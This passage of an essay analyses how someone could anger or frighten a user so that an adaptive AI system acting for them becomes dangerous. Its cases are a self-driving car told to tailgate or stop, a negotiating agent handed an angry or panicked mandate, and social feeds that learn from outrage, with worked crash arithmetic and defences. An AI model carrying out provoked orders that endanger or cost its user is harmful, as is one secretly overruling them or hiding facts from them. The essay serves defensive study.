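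The training session is also a weakness because it is so short. If someone enrages the driver for five of its fifteen minutes, a third of the data will describe an angry person, and the profile may keep that style for as long as the car uses it. PEDRA blends each new estimate of the driver's habits with the old one, giving the old one nine tenths of the weight. This smooths out jitter, but it happens about ten times a second, too often to smooth out a mood that lasts for minutes.

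### What researchers have measured in angry drivers

The best-known figures come from a University of Warwick review, *The relationship between aggressive driving and driver performance* (Su, Woodman and colleagues, 2023), which covered 34 studies with 1,731 participants and pooled those that reported comparable measures. Aggressive drivers went 5.32 km/h faster than control groups (95 per cent confidence interval 3.27 to 7.37), based on eight studies with 639 people. They also made 2.51 times more driving errors (1.32 to 3.71), but that estimate comes from five studies with only 136 people. *University of Warwick studies effects of road rage on autonomous vehicles* (Brook-Jones, 2023) reports that participants recalled angry memories while driving a simulator, because testing aggressive drivers on real roads would be unethical.

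Another meta-analysis, *The association between driving anger and driving outcomes*, covers 51 studies and reports that driving anger correlated at 0.31 with aggressive driving, 0.24 with risky driving and 0.18 with errors. These links are clearer than the one between an angry disposition and risky choices in general, but they leave most of the variation between drivers unexplained.

In all this work, the angry person is driving. *Detecting sources of anger in automated driving* (Maillant, Jallais and Dabic, 2025) came closer to the passenger's situation by provoking people while a simulated car drove itself. The 47 participants were divided into four groups. Each person spent ten minutes writing about either an infuriating memory or their daily routine, then took a ten-minute drive with either four irritating incidents or four neutral ones.

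The incidents alone raised anger by almost 20 points out of 100, but with 10 to 13 people per group, the difference from the calm group was not statistically significant. People who had both the memory and the incidents ended up almost 30 points angrier, which was significant. Among those who wrote about the memory but had a neutral drive, the anger had largely faded by the end. This suggests that an attacker can't rely on a single rude manoeuvre, that it works better on someone who is already angry, and that the car has to act within minutes.

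### An order to close the gap

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second, and normally stays two seconds behind the car in front. Another driver tailgates it, overtakes, cuts in and slows down. The attack would then go through the four steps like this:

1. **The provocation.** Drivers commonly name weaving and cutting in as causes of anger, as Maillant and colleagues note, but their own staged incidents had uneven effects. Some participants barely reacted, perhaps because they were content to let the car deal with it.
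2. **The provoked shift.** The passenger shouts at the car to get right up behind the other driver. This step is an inference. Angry people drive faster themselves, but no known experiment has given them a car to order about.
3. **The car follows.** It drops its two-second gap for one of half a second. Drive My Way shortened its headway on aggressive instructions, but by about half a second rather than one and a half, and the instructions came from a prepared set, not from furious passengers.
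4. **The harm.** The driver in front brakes hard and the car hits him. This is a calculation, not an observation.

At 30 metres a second, a two-second gap is 60 metres and a half-second gap is 15, so the passenger's order shortens the gap by 45 metres. If the driver in front brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the car takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7, the driver in front stops after 56 metres and the car after 79. The car therefore needs a gap of at least 23 metres. It stops with 37 metres to spare if the gap is 60 metres, but if the gap is 15 it hits the vehicle in front at a relative speed of about 24 km/h.

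The smaller change that Wang, Jiang and colleagues measured would not have caused this crash. Cutting the time gap from 2.35 to 1.79 seconds at the same speed shortens the distance from about 70 metres to 54, which is more than twice the distance the car needs to avoid it.

Some attackers would gain from the crash itself. People who stage collisions for insurance money often brake in front of someone, since insurers tend to blame the driver behind. An adaptive car with an angry passenger would follow too closely, so they would not have to find a driver who already does. *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* (Song, Ozmen and colleagues, 2023) describes a different kind of attack, using manoeuvres found by automated search that make the car itself misjudge the road. These work even without a passenger.

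### An order to stop

Fear could lead a passenger to give the opposite order. A van driver swerves towards the car several times on a dark motorway, and the passenger shouts at the car to stop immediately. If the car obeys, it stops in a lane of moving traffic.

A driver approaching from behind at 108 km/h needs 109 metres to stop, assuming a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared. If a bend hides the stationary car until the driver is 80 metres away, the driver hits it at about 73 km/h. The van driver may also have wanted the car to stop so he could rob the passenger.

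There is less evidence for this version. In Drive My Way, conservative instructions made the car slow down behind a road blockage, and sometimes stop, until the opposite lane was clear, but the paper did not test a panicked order to stop in moving traffic. The attacker also can't be sure what the passenger will ask for. Kugler and colleagues found that fear made people take more risks when the danger came from another person, which suggests that some passengers would tell the car to speed away.

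A minimum gap to the car in front doesn't help here, because the danger to a stopped car comes from behind. PEDRA's minimum rear margin is one metre, which is no protection from a vehicle approaching at motorway speed. The designers would need a separate rule about where the car may stop. For example, the car could treat "stop now" as an order to pull over at the nearest safe place, and brake in the lane only when its sensors detect a hazard ahead.

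That rule also has a drawback, since the passenger may have seen a child the sensors missed, or there may be smoke in the cabin. Overruling an order to stop is harder to justify than overruling an order to tailgate, because a calm, well-informed passenger might have good reasons to stop.

### What production cars allow

Tesla lets drivers choose how assertively its driver-assistance system drives. The system, which Tesla has sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called "Mad Max". SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* reproduces the release note, which promised "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY", an existing profile, but did not mention following distance.

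The American road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), asked Tesla for information about the new mode but said that the human driver remained fully responsible. Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) adds that NHTSA was already investigating 2.9 million Teslas, based on 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those reports concerned the system as a whole, so they don't show that assertive settings caused the crashes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that in October 2026 the agency also began to assess a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones.

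European regulators went further and limited what the driver could ask for. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system in April 2026 with a setting that let drivers exceed the speed limit by up to 50 per cent. Sweden objected, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, also objected, and its *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) called on the EU to reject two of the speed functions.

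Germany offered its support if Tesla capped the excess over the speed limit at 10 per cent. *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* (Nedelea) reports that the transport ministry accepted that small excesses can sometimes smooth traffic. On 3 November 2026 RDW announced that it had approved the lower cap, which Tesla had requested (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*). Drivers must now also keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h (San Vicente, 2026, *Fini les excès de vitesse, Tesla met à jour son FSD*).

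The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026), described two further changes. The driver's chosen excess resets to zero each time the car starts, and the other speed functions are off by default. An EU-wide vote on the system was due in December.

None of these rules is explicitly about provocation, but they would limit its effect. The cap restricts the speed an angry driver can set, and the reset keeps that setting from carrying over to the next trip. The rules also show that step three needs no machine learning, since an angry driver can pick the fastest profile from a menu. It is unknown whether angry drivers do this.

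### A fixed safety envelope

The European cap is part of what engineers call a safety envelope, a set of limits on things like speed and distance within which the car must stay. The envelope is fixed if no passenger preference can change it, whether stated, chosen from a menu or revealed over years of driving. The car can still adapt freely within those limits.

PEDRA limits its learned margins with an envelope of this kind. The front margin may never fall below the distance that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires, and each side margin must be at least 0.8 metres or a quarter of the lane's width, whichever is larger. MAVERIC also leaves final control of following distance to a conventional controller with its own safety limits. In Drive My Way, by contrast, the minimum time to collision used in training depends on the instruction, so an aggressive instruction reduces the safety margin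 itself. Experts reviewed the values, which limits the reduction somewhat, but an angry passenger still gets the smallest margin they approved.

In the tailgating scenario, a fixed minimum gap of 23 metres would have prevented the crash. The passenger could still have made the car close the gap from 60 metres to 23, but it would have stopped just in time. That minimum would not be enough in all conditions, though. If worn tyres and a wet road limit the car's braking to 5 metres per second squared while the driver in front still manages 8, the car needs a gap of 49 metres. The car's safety limits should therefore change with the condition of the road and the car, but not with the passenger's wishes.

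Setting a minimum margin in the software also doesn't guarantee that the car will keep it on the road. PEDRA's high-risk profile broke the safety rules 30 per cent of the time on the risky routes, even though its margins had the same lower limits as the cautious profile's. One likely reason is that a car that normally travels close to the limit has no room to spare when other drivers cut in. Another may be that PEDRA applies the limits before smoothing the result over time, so when the required distance suddenly grows, the margin the car uses takes about a second to make up nine tenths of the difference.

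The envelope also permits plenty of bad behaviour. Su and colleagues found that aggressive drivers drove 5.32 km/h faster than control groups, and a 10 per cent excess is larger than that on any road with a limit above 53 km/h. An angry passenger could have the car change lanes repeatedly to stay in front of the other driver, or follow him home at a safe distance. An attacker with friends waiting might even want to be followed. If someone stands in front of the car to frighten its passenger, the minimum distance keeps the car where it is.

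The fixed limits do slow the car in an emergency. If a passenger is bleeding and the hospital is 20 kilometres away on a clear road with a limit of 100 km/h, a car capped at 10 per cent over the limit takes just under 11 minutes to get there. At 150 km/h, which Tesla's earlier European setting allowed, it would take 8.

Roger Woodman, one of the Warwick researchers, has suggested that cars could monitor their drivers and respond to anger by quieting the cabin, playing relaxing music or slowing down. This would reverse the attack's effect, since provoking the driver would make the car more cautious. But the car would have to recognise anger, which a fixed envelope does not require, and Maillant and colleagues found no significant correlation between how angry their participants felt and their heart and breathing measurements.

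The envelope limits only the software, so it doesn't work if the person can take over the driving. In July 2026, American investigators confirmed that a Tesla driver had overridden the system in a fatal crash (Campbell, 2026, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*). Nothing suggests that anyone had provoked that driver, but in a car with pedals, an angry person can still tailgate even if the envelope prevents the AI from doing it for them.

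## Negotiation: angering or rushing the person behind the agent

A negotiation can last for days, whereas a car has to act on its passenger's order within seconds, so a third party has more chances to provoke the user in a negotiation. In delegated bargaining, the user decides what they want from a deal and an AI agent negotiates for them. The user gives the agent a mandate, which consists of their reservation price (the worst price they would accept) and their priorities, such as quick payment or a long warranty.

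Firms already use such agents. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, give the example of Walmart, which uses them for minor contracts with thousands of suppliers. They also mention Project Deal, in which agents traded the personal belongings of employees at the AI company Anthropic, and the employees took no part in the haggling.

A mandate can be sealed, so that the user cannot change it until the talks end, or live, so that the user can revise it at any point. A live mandate is useful because people often find out what they want by bargaining. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) describes an older negotiation program that worked out deals from what its users had wanted at the start. The users found these deals unattractive because their preferences had since shifted. People also like to stay in charge. In another study the paper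 cites, more than 200 participants preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when an AI negotiated for them. But a live mandate also lets anyone who can provoke the user influence the agent's instructions during the talks.

### The seller, the buyer and the rival

Suppose someone is selling a used printing press and would accept 90 (all prices are in thousands of pounds). One buyer would pay up to 100. A rival also thinks the press is worth 100 but can raise only 92. The seller's agent knows it can always get 92 from the rival, so it bargains with the first buyer over a price between 92 and 100. An even split would give 96.

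The rival can't outbid the first buyer, so he phones the seller. He accurately reports that the first buyer has been telling people in the trade that the press is scrap and its owner a fool. The furious seller orders the agent to demand at least 105. The agent does so, and the first buyer buys a different press. By the next morning the seller has calmed down and would take 90 again, but only the rival is left. He buys the press, which is worth 100, for 92, which is 4 less than the seller would have got without the provocation.

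The agent would find nothing wrong with this sale, because the seller really gave the order, the rival told the truth, and the final price is above the reservation price. The sale would also pass the automatic profitability check that Liang and Xu recommend. They recommend it because the weakest models they tested accepted loss-making contracts in 19.2 per cent of negotiations.

The agent would also pass a more theoretical test. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood give agents and their principals separate payoffs for the same outcomes, and count an agent as perfectly aligned when its preferences match its principal's. If anger changes the seller's preferences and the agent copies the change, the agent stays perfectly aligned by this measure, even though it now works against what the seller wants when calm.

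The rival's plan can fail, though. If the angry seller had demanded 99 instead of 105, the first buyer might have paid it, and the seller would have gained 3. Since the seller loses 4 when the demand is too high and gains 3 when it succeeds, the provocation hurts the seller on average only if the demand is too high more than three times in seven. The plan also depends on the first buyer leaving before the seller calms down.

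### Whether anger makes people refuse good offers

The best evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. *Unfairness, Anger, and Spite* (Pillutla and Murnighan, 1996) proposed that people who receive a small offer see it as unfair, become angry and reject it out of spite. Participants' reported anger predicted rejections better than their ratings of unfairness did, according to the literature review in *Frustration and anger in the Ultimatum Game* (Aina, Battigalli and Gamba, 2020). But Pillutla and Murnighan measured anger without causing it, so they could not show that it produced the rejections.

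In *The enduring impact of transient emotions on decision making*, Andrade and Ariely angered some students with a film clip in which an employee smashes his firm's architectural models after an arrogant boss fires him. Other students watched an episode of the sitcom *Friends*. Each student then received an offer of $2.50 out of $10 from a stranger who had nothing to do with what they had watched. Of the angry students, 73 per cent rejected the offer, compared with 40 per cent of the happy ones. This suggests that a rival could spoil a sale by angering the seller about something unrelated to it. However, only 51 students received the offer, and without a group in a neutral mood we can't tell how much of the gap arose because the happy students were more agreeable.

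The effect also outlasted the anger. After a dull 20-minute task, the two groups no longer differed in how angry they felt. Each student then proposed a split of another $10. The students who had been angry asked for $5.80 on average and the others for $6.50. Andrade and Ariely suggest that people treat their earlier choices as evidence of what they value, so someone who has rejected an unfair offer decides that they care about fairness. Similarly, a seller who demanded 105 for the press in anger might still demand it when calm, because they had concluded that it was worth that much.

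Other researchers doubt that anger causes people to reject unfair offers. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* compared the ultimatum game with an "impunity" game, in which a rejection costs the proposer nothing. People reported more anger in the impunity game but rejected fewer offers, which suggests that they reject unfair offers to enforce a standard, and only when rejection affects the other player. *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* found a smaller drop, with 30 to 40 per cent of people rejecting unfair offers in an impunity game and 60 to 70 per cent in the usual one. If enforcing a standard is the main motive, the user would still defend some angry-looking refusals the next day, and the agent should carry those out.

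An opponent who shows anger can make people concede more. *Emotion in social conflict* (van Kleef, 2004) describes an experiment in which 128 Amsterdam students each tried to sell a batch of mobile phones. The buyer was really a computer program that made everyone the same offers. Between rounds, the students read what they thought were the buyer's private comments, such as "This offer makes me really angry". Over six rounds, students with an angry buyer lowered their demands by 210 points out of a possible 760, compared with 173 for those whose buyer showed no emotion and 122 for those with a happy buyer.

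The students who faced an angry buyer became angrier themselves but conceded more. A second experiment, with 103 students, indicated that participants took the buyer's anger as a sign that he was near his limit. According to *The interpersonal effects of anger and happiness in negotiations (2004)*, the published version of this work, the effect disappeared when the buyer was making large concessions. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite a study in which anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives.

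A buyer who wants a lower price may therefore benefit from seeming angry about the seller's offer. The rival in the example instead wants the seller to feel insulted enough to refuse.

People seem able to choose when to provoke. *Materazzi effect and the strategic use of anger in competitive interactions (2014)* found that participants were more likely to anger an opponent when anger would make the opponent perform worse. Discover's *Angering Your Opponent Is a Good Strategy* explains that anger improved performance in a test of strength but reduced it in a test of mental focus. People also use what they know about someone's mood. In *How Is the Boss's Mood Today?*, players were more likely to propose keeping three quarters of the money when they knew the other player had just watched a funny sitcom rather than an angry film clip. They largely stopped using this information when they learned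 that the other player knew they had it.

### False deadlines

A buyer can also hurry the seller. Suppose the rival is not involved, and the buyer phones the seller and falsely claims that his head office will cancel the purchase at five o'clock. The seller panics and tells the agent to take whatever it can get by then, and the agent accepts 91.

Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of haggling, now a standard one, gives an idea of how much impatience can cost. The two sides take turns making offers, and each has a discount factor. A factor of 0.9 means a deal in the next round is worth nine tenths of the same deal now. If both sides have a factor of 0.9 and the buyer makes the first offer, the press sells for 94.7. If the seller's factor falls to 0.5, the price drops to 90.9.

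Liang and Xu point out that delegation splits this impatience into what the user really loses by waiting and how impatient the instructions make the agent. Across 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, they changed the patience written into the prompts, along with other factors. Patience explained 90 per cent of the resulting variation in how the agents divided the gains. A false deadline doesn't change what the user really loses by waiting, but the panicked user makes the agent less patient. In the experiments, though, the researchers chose the patience settings, and both agents knew them.

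This attack relies on a lie as well as on fear, since the seller would withdraw the order if they learned there was no deadline. The agent could therefore check the buyer's claim, for example by asking the buyer to confirm the deadline in writing or by finding out whether similar presses are selling quickly.

There is less evidence that rushing people makes them give way. Aina and colleagues cite a 2003 experiment in which people rejected ultimatum offers more often when they were forced to answer quickly. A rushed seller might therefore refuse the deal, particularly if the offer is insulting.

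Waiting can have the reverse effect. Grimm and Mengel (2010), in *Let me sleep on it*, had 168 students in Maastricht play the ultimatum game for €10. Half of those who received offers could answer at once, while the other half first spent about ten minutes on a questionnaire. Nobody accepted an offer of €1 immediately, but 66 per cent did after the delay. For offers of €2, acceptance rose from 16 to 75 per cent. Each group had only 42 responders, and most didn't get such low offers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

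*Cooling-Off in Negotiations* tested a longer delay of 24 hours in a large internet experiment. The delay reduced rejections when people played for lottery tickets with several large prizes, but not when they played for cash.

A compulsory pause would also help some opponents. Given how people responded in Grimm and Mengel's experiment, a proposer's most profitable offer would have been €5 when the other player could answer at once, but €1 when there was a delay. If buyers knew that every seller's agent imposed a pause, they could offer less. The prospect of an angry refusal protects the seller, much as resentment made extortion unprofitable in the prisoner's dilemma.

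### Provoking the agent or its user

Provoking the agent directly is less promising than provoking its user. Vaccaro and Curhan argue that AI agents can stay friendly when others are hostile and start the next negotiation unaffected by the last one, whereas people's behaviour shifts with emotion and fatigue. Agents have other weaknesses. Yang and Nyarko cite work in which people exploited AI negotiators through persistence and adversarial prompts (messages written to make a model misbehave). Provoking the user doesn't require exploiting the agent in this way, because it can change the instructions the agent receives, and an agent that stays calm can still carry out orders its user gave in anger.

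Luca, Singh and Lepri (2026), in *Deal Me Maybe*, give some idea of what such instructions could do. They had AI buyers and sellers negotiate over 350 real products, using five language models. The prompt gave each agent one of five emotions or left it neutral, which made 36 combinations. The emotional prompts also included advice, which for anger was to respond firmly and resist aggressive requests for discounts. These are some of the results for buyers:

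| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Rejection | No result before time ran out | Average discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 15.3% | 56.9% | 27.7% | 8.6% |
| Angry | 0.4% | 87.2% | 12.4% | 0.0% |
| Fearful | 3.5% | 54.9% | 41.6% | 17.4% |
| Happy | 28.9% | 30.3% | 40.8% | 10.1% |

Deal rates were low partly because, in half the conditions, the buyer's budget was below the lowest price the seller could accept, so the right result was no deal. This affected all the emotions equally, so it doesn't explain why angry buyers made so few deals. Sellers lowered their prices about twice as fast for angry buyers as for neutral ones, but the angry buyers nearly always walked away before they could benefit. The seller in the printing-press example made a similar mistake.

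Fear did not make the agents give in. Fearful buyers rarely reached a deal and often ran out of time, but they got the biggest discounts when they did agree. This looks more like the paralysis that some attackers want than a panicked sale. However, the agents were advised to avoid risky concessions when fearful, which is nearly the opposite of being told to sell by five o'clock at any price.

The results were similar when Luca and colleagues named the emotion without adding any advice. A user who types "I'm furious, don't let them push you around" could therefore have a similar effect, though nobody provoked a real user in this study. The five models, which include GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026, which may be better at distinguishing a user's mood from their interests.

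### Keeping insults from the user

The agent could protect the user by not passing on the opponent's insults. It would report that the buyer has offered 94 and thinks the press needs a new motor, but leave out the buyer's opinion of the seller. Yang and Nyarko cite an experiment in which a language model rephrased one person's messages in a heated political exchange. The rephrasing improved the other person's experience without changing anyone's views.

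One drawback of polite summaries is that they can hide the buyer's anger. The students in Van Kleef's study used that anger to judge how much further the buyer would go, and a seller who can't see it might ask for too much. The agent can instead report that the buyer seems annoyed and may be about to leave, without repeating the words that would enrage the seller.

Sometimes the insult is also a good reason to refuse. A person selling a family business may not want to hand its staff over to a buyer who sneers at them, and would feel the same when calm. If the agent hides the sneer to get a better price, it oversteps, because it withholds a fact that its user would have acted on. The user should decide in advance whether the agent filters out insults, and should be able to read the original messages at any time. Some users will then read them and lose their temper, but that is better than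 an agent secretly deciding what they may know.

The filter covers only what passes through the agent. It could stop a buyer's rude message, but it would not have helped in the example, where the rival phoned the seller.

Yang and Nyarko tested a different kind of go-between, one that works after the two sides have agreed. They had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In one group, the AI model GPT-4.1 then interviewed each person confidentially and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it, as 65 of 75 pairs did. People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, versus 4.90 for people without this help, though some of the difference may come from the extra attention they received.

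This could give a user who made a deal in anger or panic a chance to reconsider, but it would recover little of the money. The AI left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added terms, such as those for payment and transfer. The rival in the example would have no reason to pay more than 92, and the first buyer has already gone.

### Holding the user to limits set beforehand

The user can set limits before the talks, and these work however the provocation arrives. Aina and colleagues tested something similar with a version of the ultimatum game in which the proposer could choose a roughly equal split or make a greedy offer. Responders who decided after seeing a greedy offer rejected it more often than those who had to say beforehand what they would do if they got one.

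Bocconi University's *Anger Can Hurt Us and Others* explains that imagining a bad offer is not enough to cause the frustration that leads people to reject it. However, Aina and colleagues also raised the responder's payoff from the fair split, which should have made the greedy offer more frustrating, and found no significant effect. Earlier comparisons of decisions about imagined and actual offers had given mixed results.

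A reservation price alone would not have protected the seller of the printing press. A minimum of 90 stops the agent from selling for less, but the angry seller asked for too much, and the panicked seller's price of 91 was still above the minimum. To guard against anger, the seller would need to tell the agent to accept any offer of 95 or more, and make that instruction hard to cancel during the talks.

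Like other commitments, a sealed mandate could block changes the seller has good reason to make. Suppose a third buyer offers 110. An agent with a sealed mandate would still sell to the first buyer at 96, losing the seller 14. If sealing the mandate saves 4 whenever it blocks a provoked change and costs 14 whenever it blocks a change like this, sealing is worthwhile only if more than about 78 per cent of changes are provoked. It would be better to let the seller raise the price at once when the agent can check the reason, such as a written offer from the third buyer, and to hold back only changes without a reason it can check.

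How far the agent may go depends on what the seller agreed to. The press belongs to the seller and the agent can't undo a sale, so only a clear earlier agreement to be overruled could justify selling it for 96 while the seller is telling the agent not to. Without one, the agent can still ask the first buyer for more time and check with the seller again after ten minutes. If the seller still wants 105, the agent should demand it. The pause does little harm if the buyer is willing to wait, but it could lose the sale if he is about to leave.

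If the seller panics, the agent would be refusing to sell, which is easier to justify because the seller keeps the press. The press is worth 90 to the seller, so refusing 91 costs the seller only 1 if the deadline is real. If the deadline is false and the agent can later get 94.7, refusing gains 3.7. On those figures, the agent should hold out unless it is at least 79 per cent sure that the deadline is real. But a seller who needs the money to pay wages on Friday would lose far more from a failed sale, and the agent may not know about the wages unless it asks.

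## Social media: outrage that teaches the feed what to show

The ranking system behind a social media feed infers what the user wants from clicks, comments and pauses, whereas a negotiating agent usually acts on an order, which it can question or delay. A furious comment can count as much as a delighted one, so a third party who angers the user can change what the feed shows without the user asking for anything.

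### From a click to a ranking

To rank posts, a platform such as Facebook or X (formerly Twitter) estimates the chance that the user will like, comment on or share each one. It multiplies each chance by a weight that its engineers have chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

In April 2023, Twitter's engagement ranking predicted ten kinds of response, including replying to a tweet and staying on it for at least two minutes, according to *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Such systems follow revealed preferences, meaning what people's behaviour suggests they want, rather than stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked.

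Suppose the system is choosing whether to show a farmer a friend's holiday photo or a political party's post calling farmers parasites. The weights below are ones Facebook used in 2018, but the probabilities are invented.

| Response | Weight | Chance for the photo | Chance for the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 30% | 1% |
| Emoji reaction | 5 | 4% | 10% |
| Significant comment | 30 | 1% | 5% |
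| **Total score** | | **0.80** | **2.01** |

The insult scores two and a half times as much as the photo, so the farmer sees it first. If he comments angrily, the system may raise its estimate of how likely he is to comment on such posts from 5 to 8 per cent. The next insult then scores 2.91.

The party doesn't need to know the farmer, because the ranking system shows the post to whoever is most likely to respond. On a motorway or in a negotiation, by contrast, the attacker has to guess what will enrage the victim.

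Facebook's own advice made the problem worse. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, once encouraged users to click the angry face on posts they disliked, according to *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). But in 2017 the company explained that it took a reaction as a stronger sign than a like that the user wanted similar posts, as Digital Trends reported. Users who followed Zuckerberg's advice were therefore signalling that they wanted more of the kind of posts they disliked.

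### Who gains from the anger

Publishers earn money from visits, political parties want votes, and some accounts post to provoke outrage because a platform or sponsor pays them for attention. None of them needs any particular reader to get angry, as long as enough readers respond. They can all count comments and shares, which gives them the advantage Dai expected attackers to have.

A state influence operation may simply want to make people angry, for instance to set two groups of citizens against each other. It could then gain even from a feed that didn't adapt, although an adaptive one would spread its posts further. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, recall that American intelligence officials said Russia used Facebook to meddle in the 2016 election, but that doesn't show how much the ranking system helped the operation. The evidence on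 publishers and political parties is better, because some of them told Facebook what they were doing.

### Facebook's 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour contact between people over solitary reading and watching. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, presented this as a way to give users more chances to interact with people they care about. Internal documents that Hagey and Horwitz reviewed for the Wall Street Journal show that Facebook was also responding to declines in comments, likes and reshares during 2017.

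The new measure, "meaningful social interactions", used the weights in the farmer's example. Further multipliers depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The change did part of what Facebook wanted by slowing the fall in comments. People also spent less time on the platform, as the company had predicted.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive material was spreading furthest. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are "guilty of saying". It drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Posts about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti wrote that his staff felt pressure to make bad content.

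Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that it had raised its share of negative posts from 50 to 80 per cent, explicitly because of the new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid them, but "you use what works". In a 2019 internal report quoted by CBS News (*European political parties complained Facebook is forcing them to take more extreme policy positions*), parties blamed the ranking for changes in their policies as well as their tone.

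These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13 per cent in the first half of 2018, and a party that runs a nasty campaign may want to blame an algorithm for it. The Washington Post therefore commissioned an independent analysis of posts by the main Polish parties. According to the version in Stars and Stripes (2021), the analysis found that a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before 2018, but negative posts were more likely to get many shares afterwards. This supports the parties' account, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the ranking change from the effects of other events in Polish politics.

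Facebook's weights can't be the only influence on how angry people were. Pew Research Center (2018) found that angry reactions to posts by members of Congress had already risen by the end of 2017, when Democrats were voicing opposition nearly five times as often as in Barack Obama's last two years in office. In a later count, Pew found about 5 million more angry than "love" reactions to such posts in both 2017 and 2018. In 2019 it found more "love" than angry reactions, even though Facebook was still rewarding angry ones.

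### How Facebook stopped rewarding the angry face

Facebook began counting every emoji reaction as five likes in 2017 and cut this to four in 2018. In 2019 its data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on political misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. They concluded that politicians were "weaponizing" the reaction. Staff proposed giving angry reactions less weight, but managers were reluctant to treat one emotion differently from another.

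In 2020, after research showed that people disliked getting angry reactions to their own posts, Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to one and a half likes. That September it cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes. The company's data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. Merrill and Oremus report that, according to one internal document, people used Facebook as much as before.

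Critics thought the press had made too much of the angry face. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* pointed out that the fivefold weight applied to all the new emojis, and the Cato Institute argued that "love" had far more influence because people clicked it 25 to 30 times as often. A 2020 document gives weekly totals of 63 billion likes, 11 billion loves and 429 million angry reactions. With each love or angry reaction counting as four likes, angry reactions made up less than 2 per cent of the points from the three.

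That average understates the angry emoji's effect on individual posts, because angry reactions were concentrated on some kinds of content. Angry people also write comments, which counted for far more. The emoji alone can't explain much, as the critics say, but the parties and publishers were mainly describing posts that started arguments.

### What experiments show about each step

To measure the effect of engagement ranking, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, a browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings varied.

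| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The ranked tweets also contained more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) and left readers with a worse opinion of it (−0.17). Because the comparison used accounts that the participants had chosen to follow, those choices don't explain the extra anger. However, the study measured only one moment, so it couldn't show whether anyone had provoked these users earlier and taught the system what to pick.

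*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X that came closer to provoking users. A browser extension reranked the feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week, after three days without changes. A language model picked out political posts that expressed at least four of eight hostile or antidemocratic attitudes, such as distrust of the other party's supporters or approval of violence. Some participants saw more of these posts and others saw fewer, and each group had its own control group.

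People who saw more of the hostile posts rated their anger about 5 points higher out of 100 while scrolling, and those who saw fewer rated it about 5 points lower. The emotional effects were no longer detectable after the experiment, but the effect on feelings about the other party lasted somewhat longer. In a survey the next day, people who had seen more hostile posts felt 2.5 degrees colder towards that party on a 100-degree scale, and those who had seen fewer felt 2.1 degrees warmer.

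The attack also requires the angry user to respond, and the evidence for that is weaker. Participants with more hostile posts in their feeds reshared 1.07 per cent of posts, against 0.52 per cent in the control group, and liked 5.46 per cent, against 4.48 per cent. Neither difference was statistically significant. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. An earlier field experiment did find that toxic content raises engagement, so the question is open. Piccardi and colleagues also did the reranking themselves, so they couldn't observe X's own system learning from an angry user.

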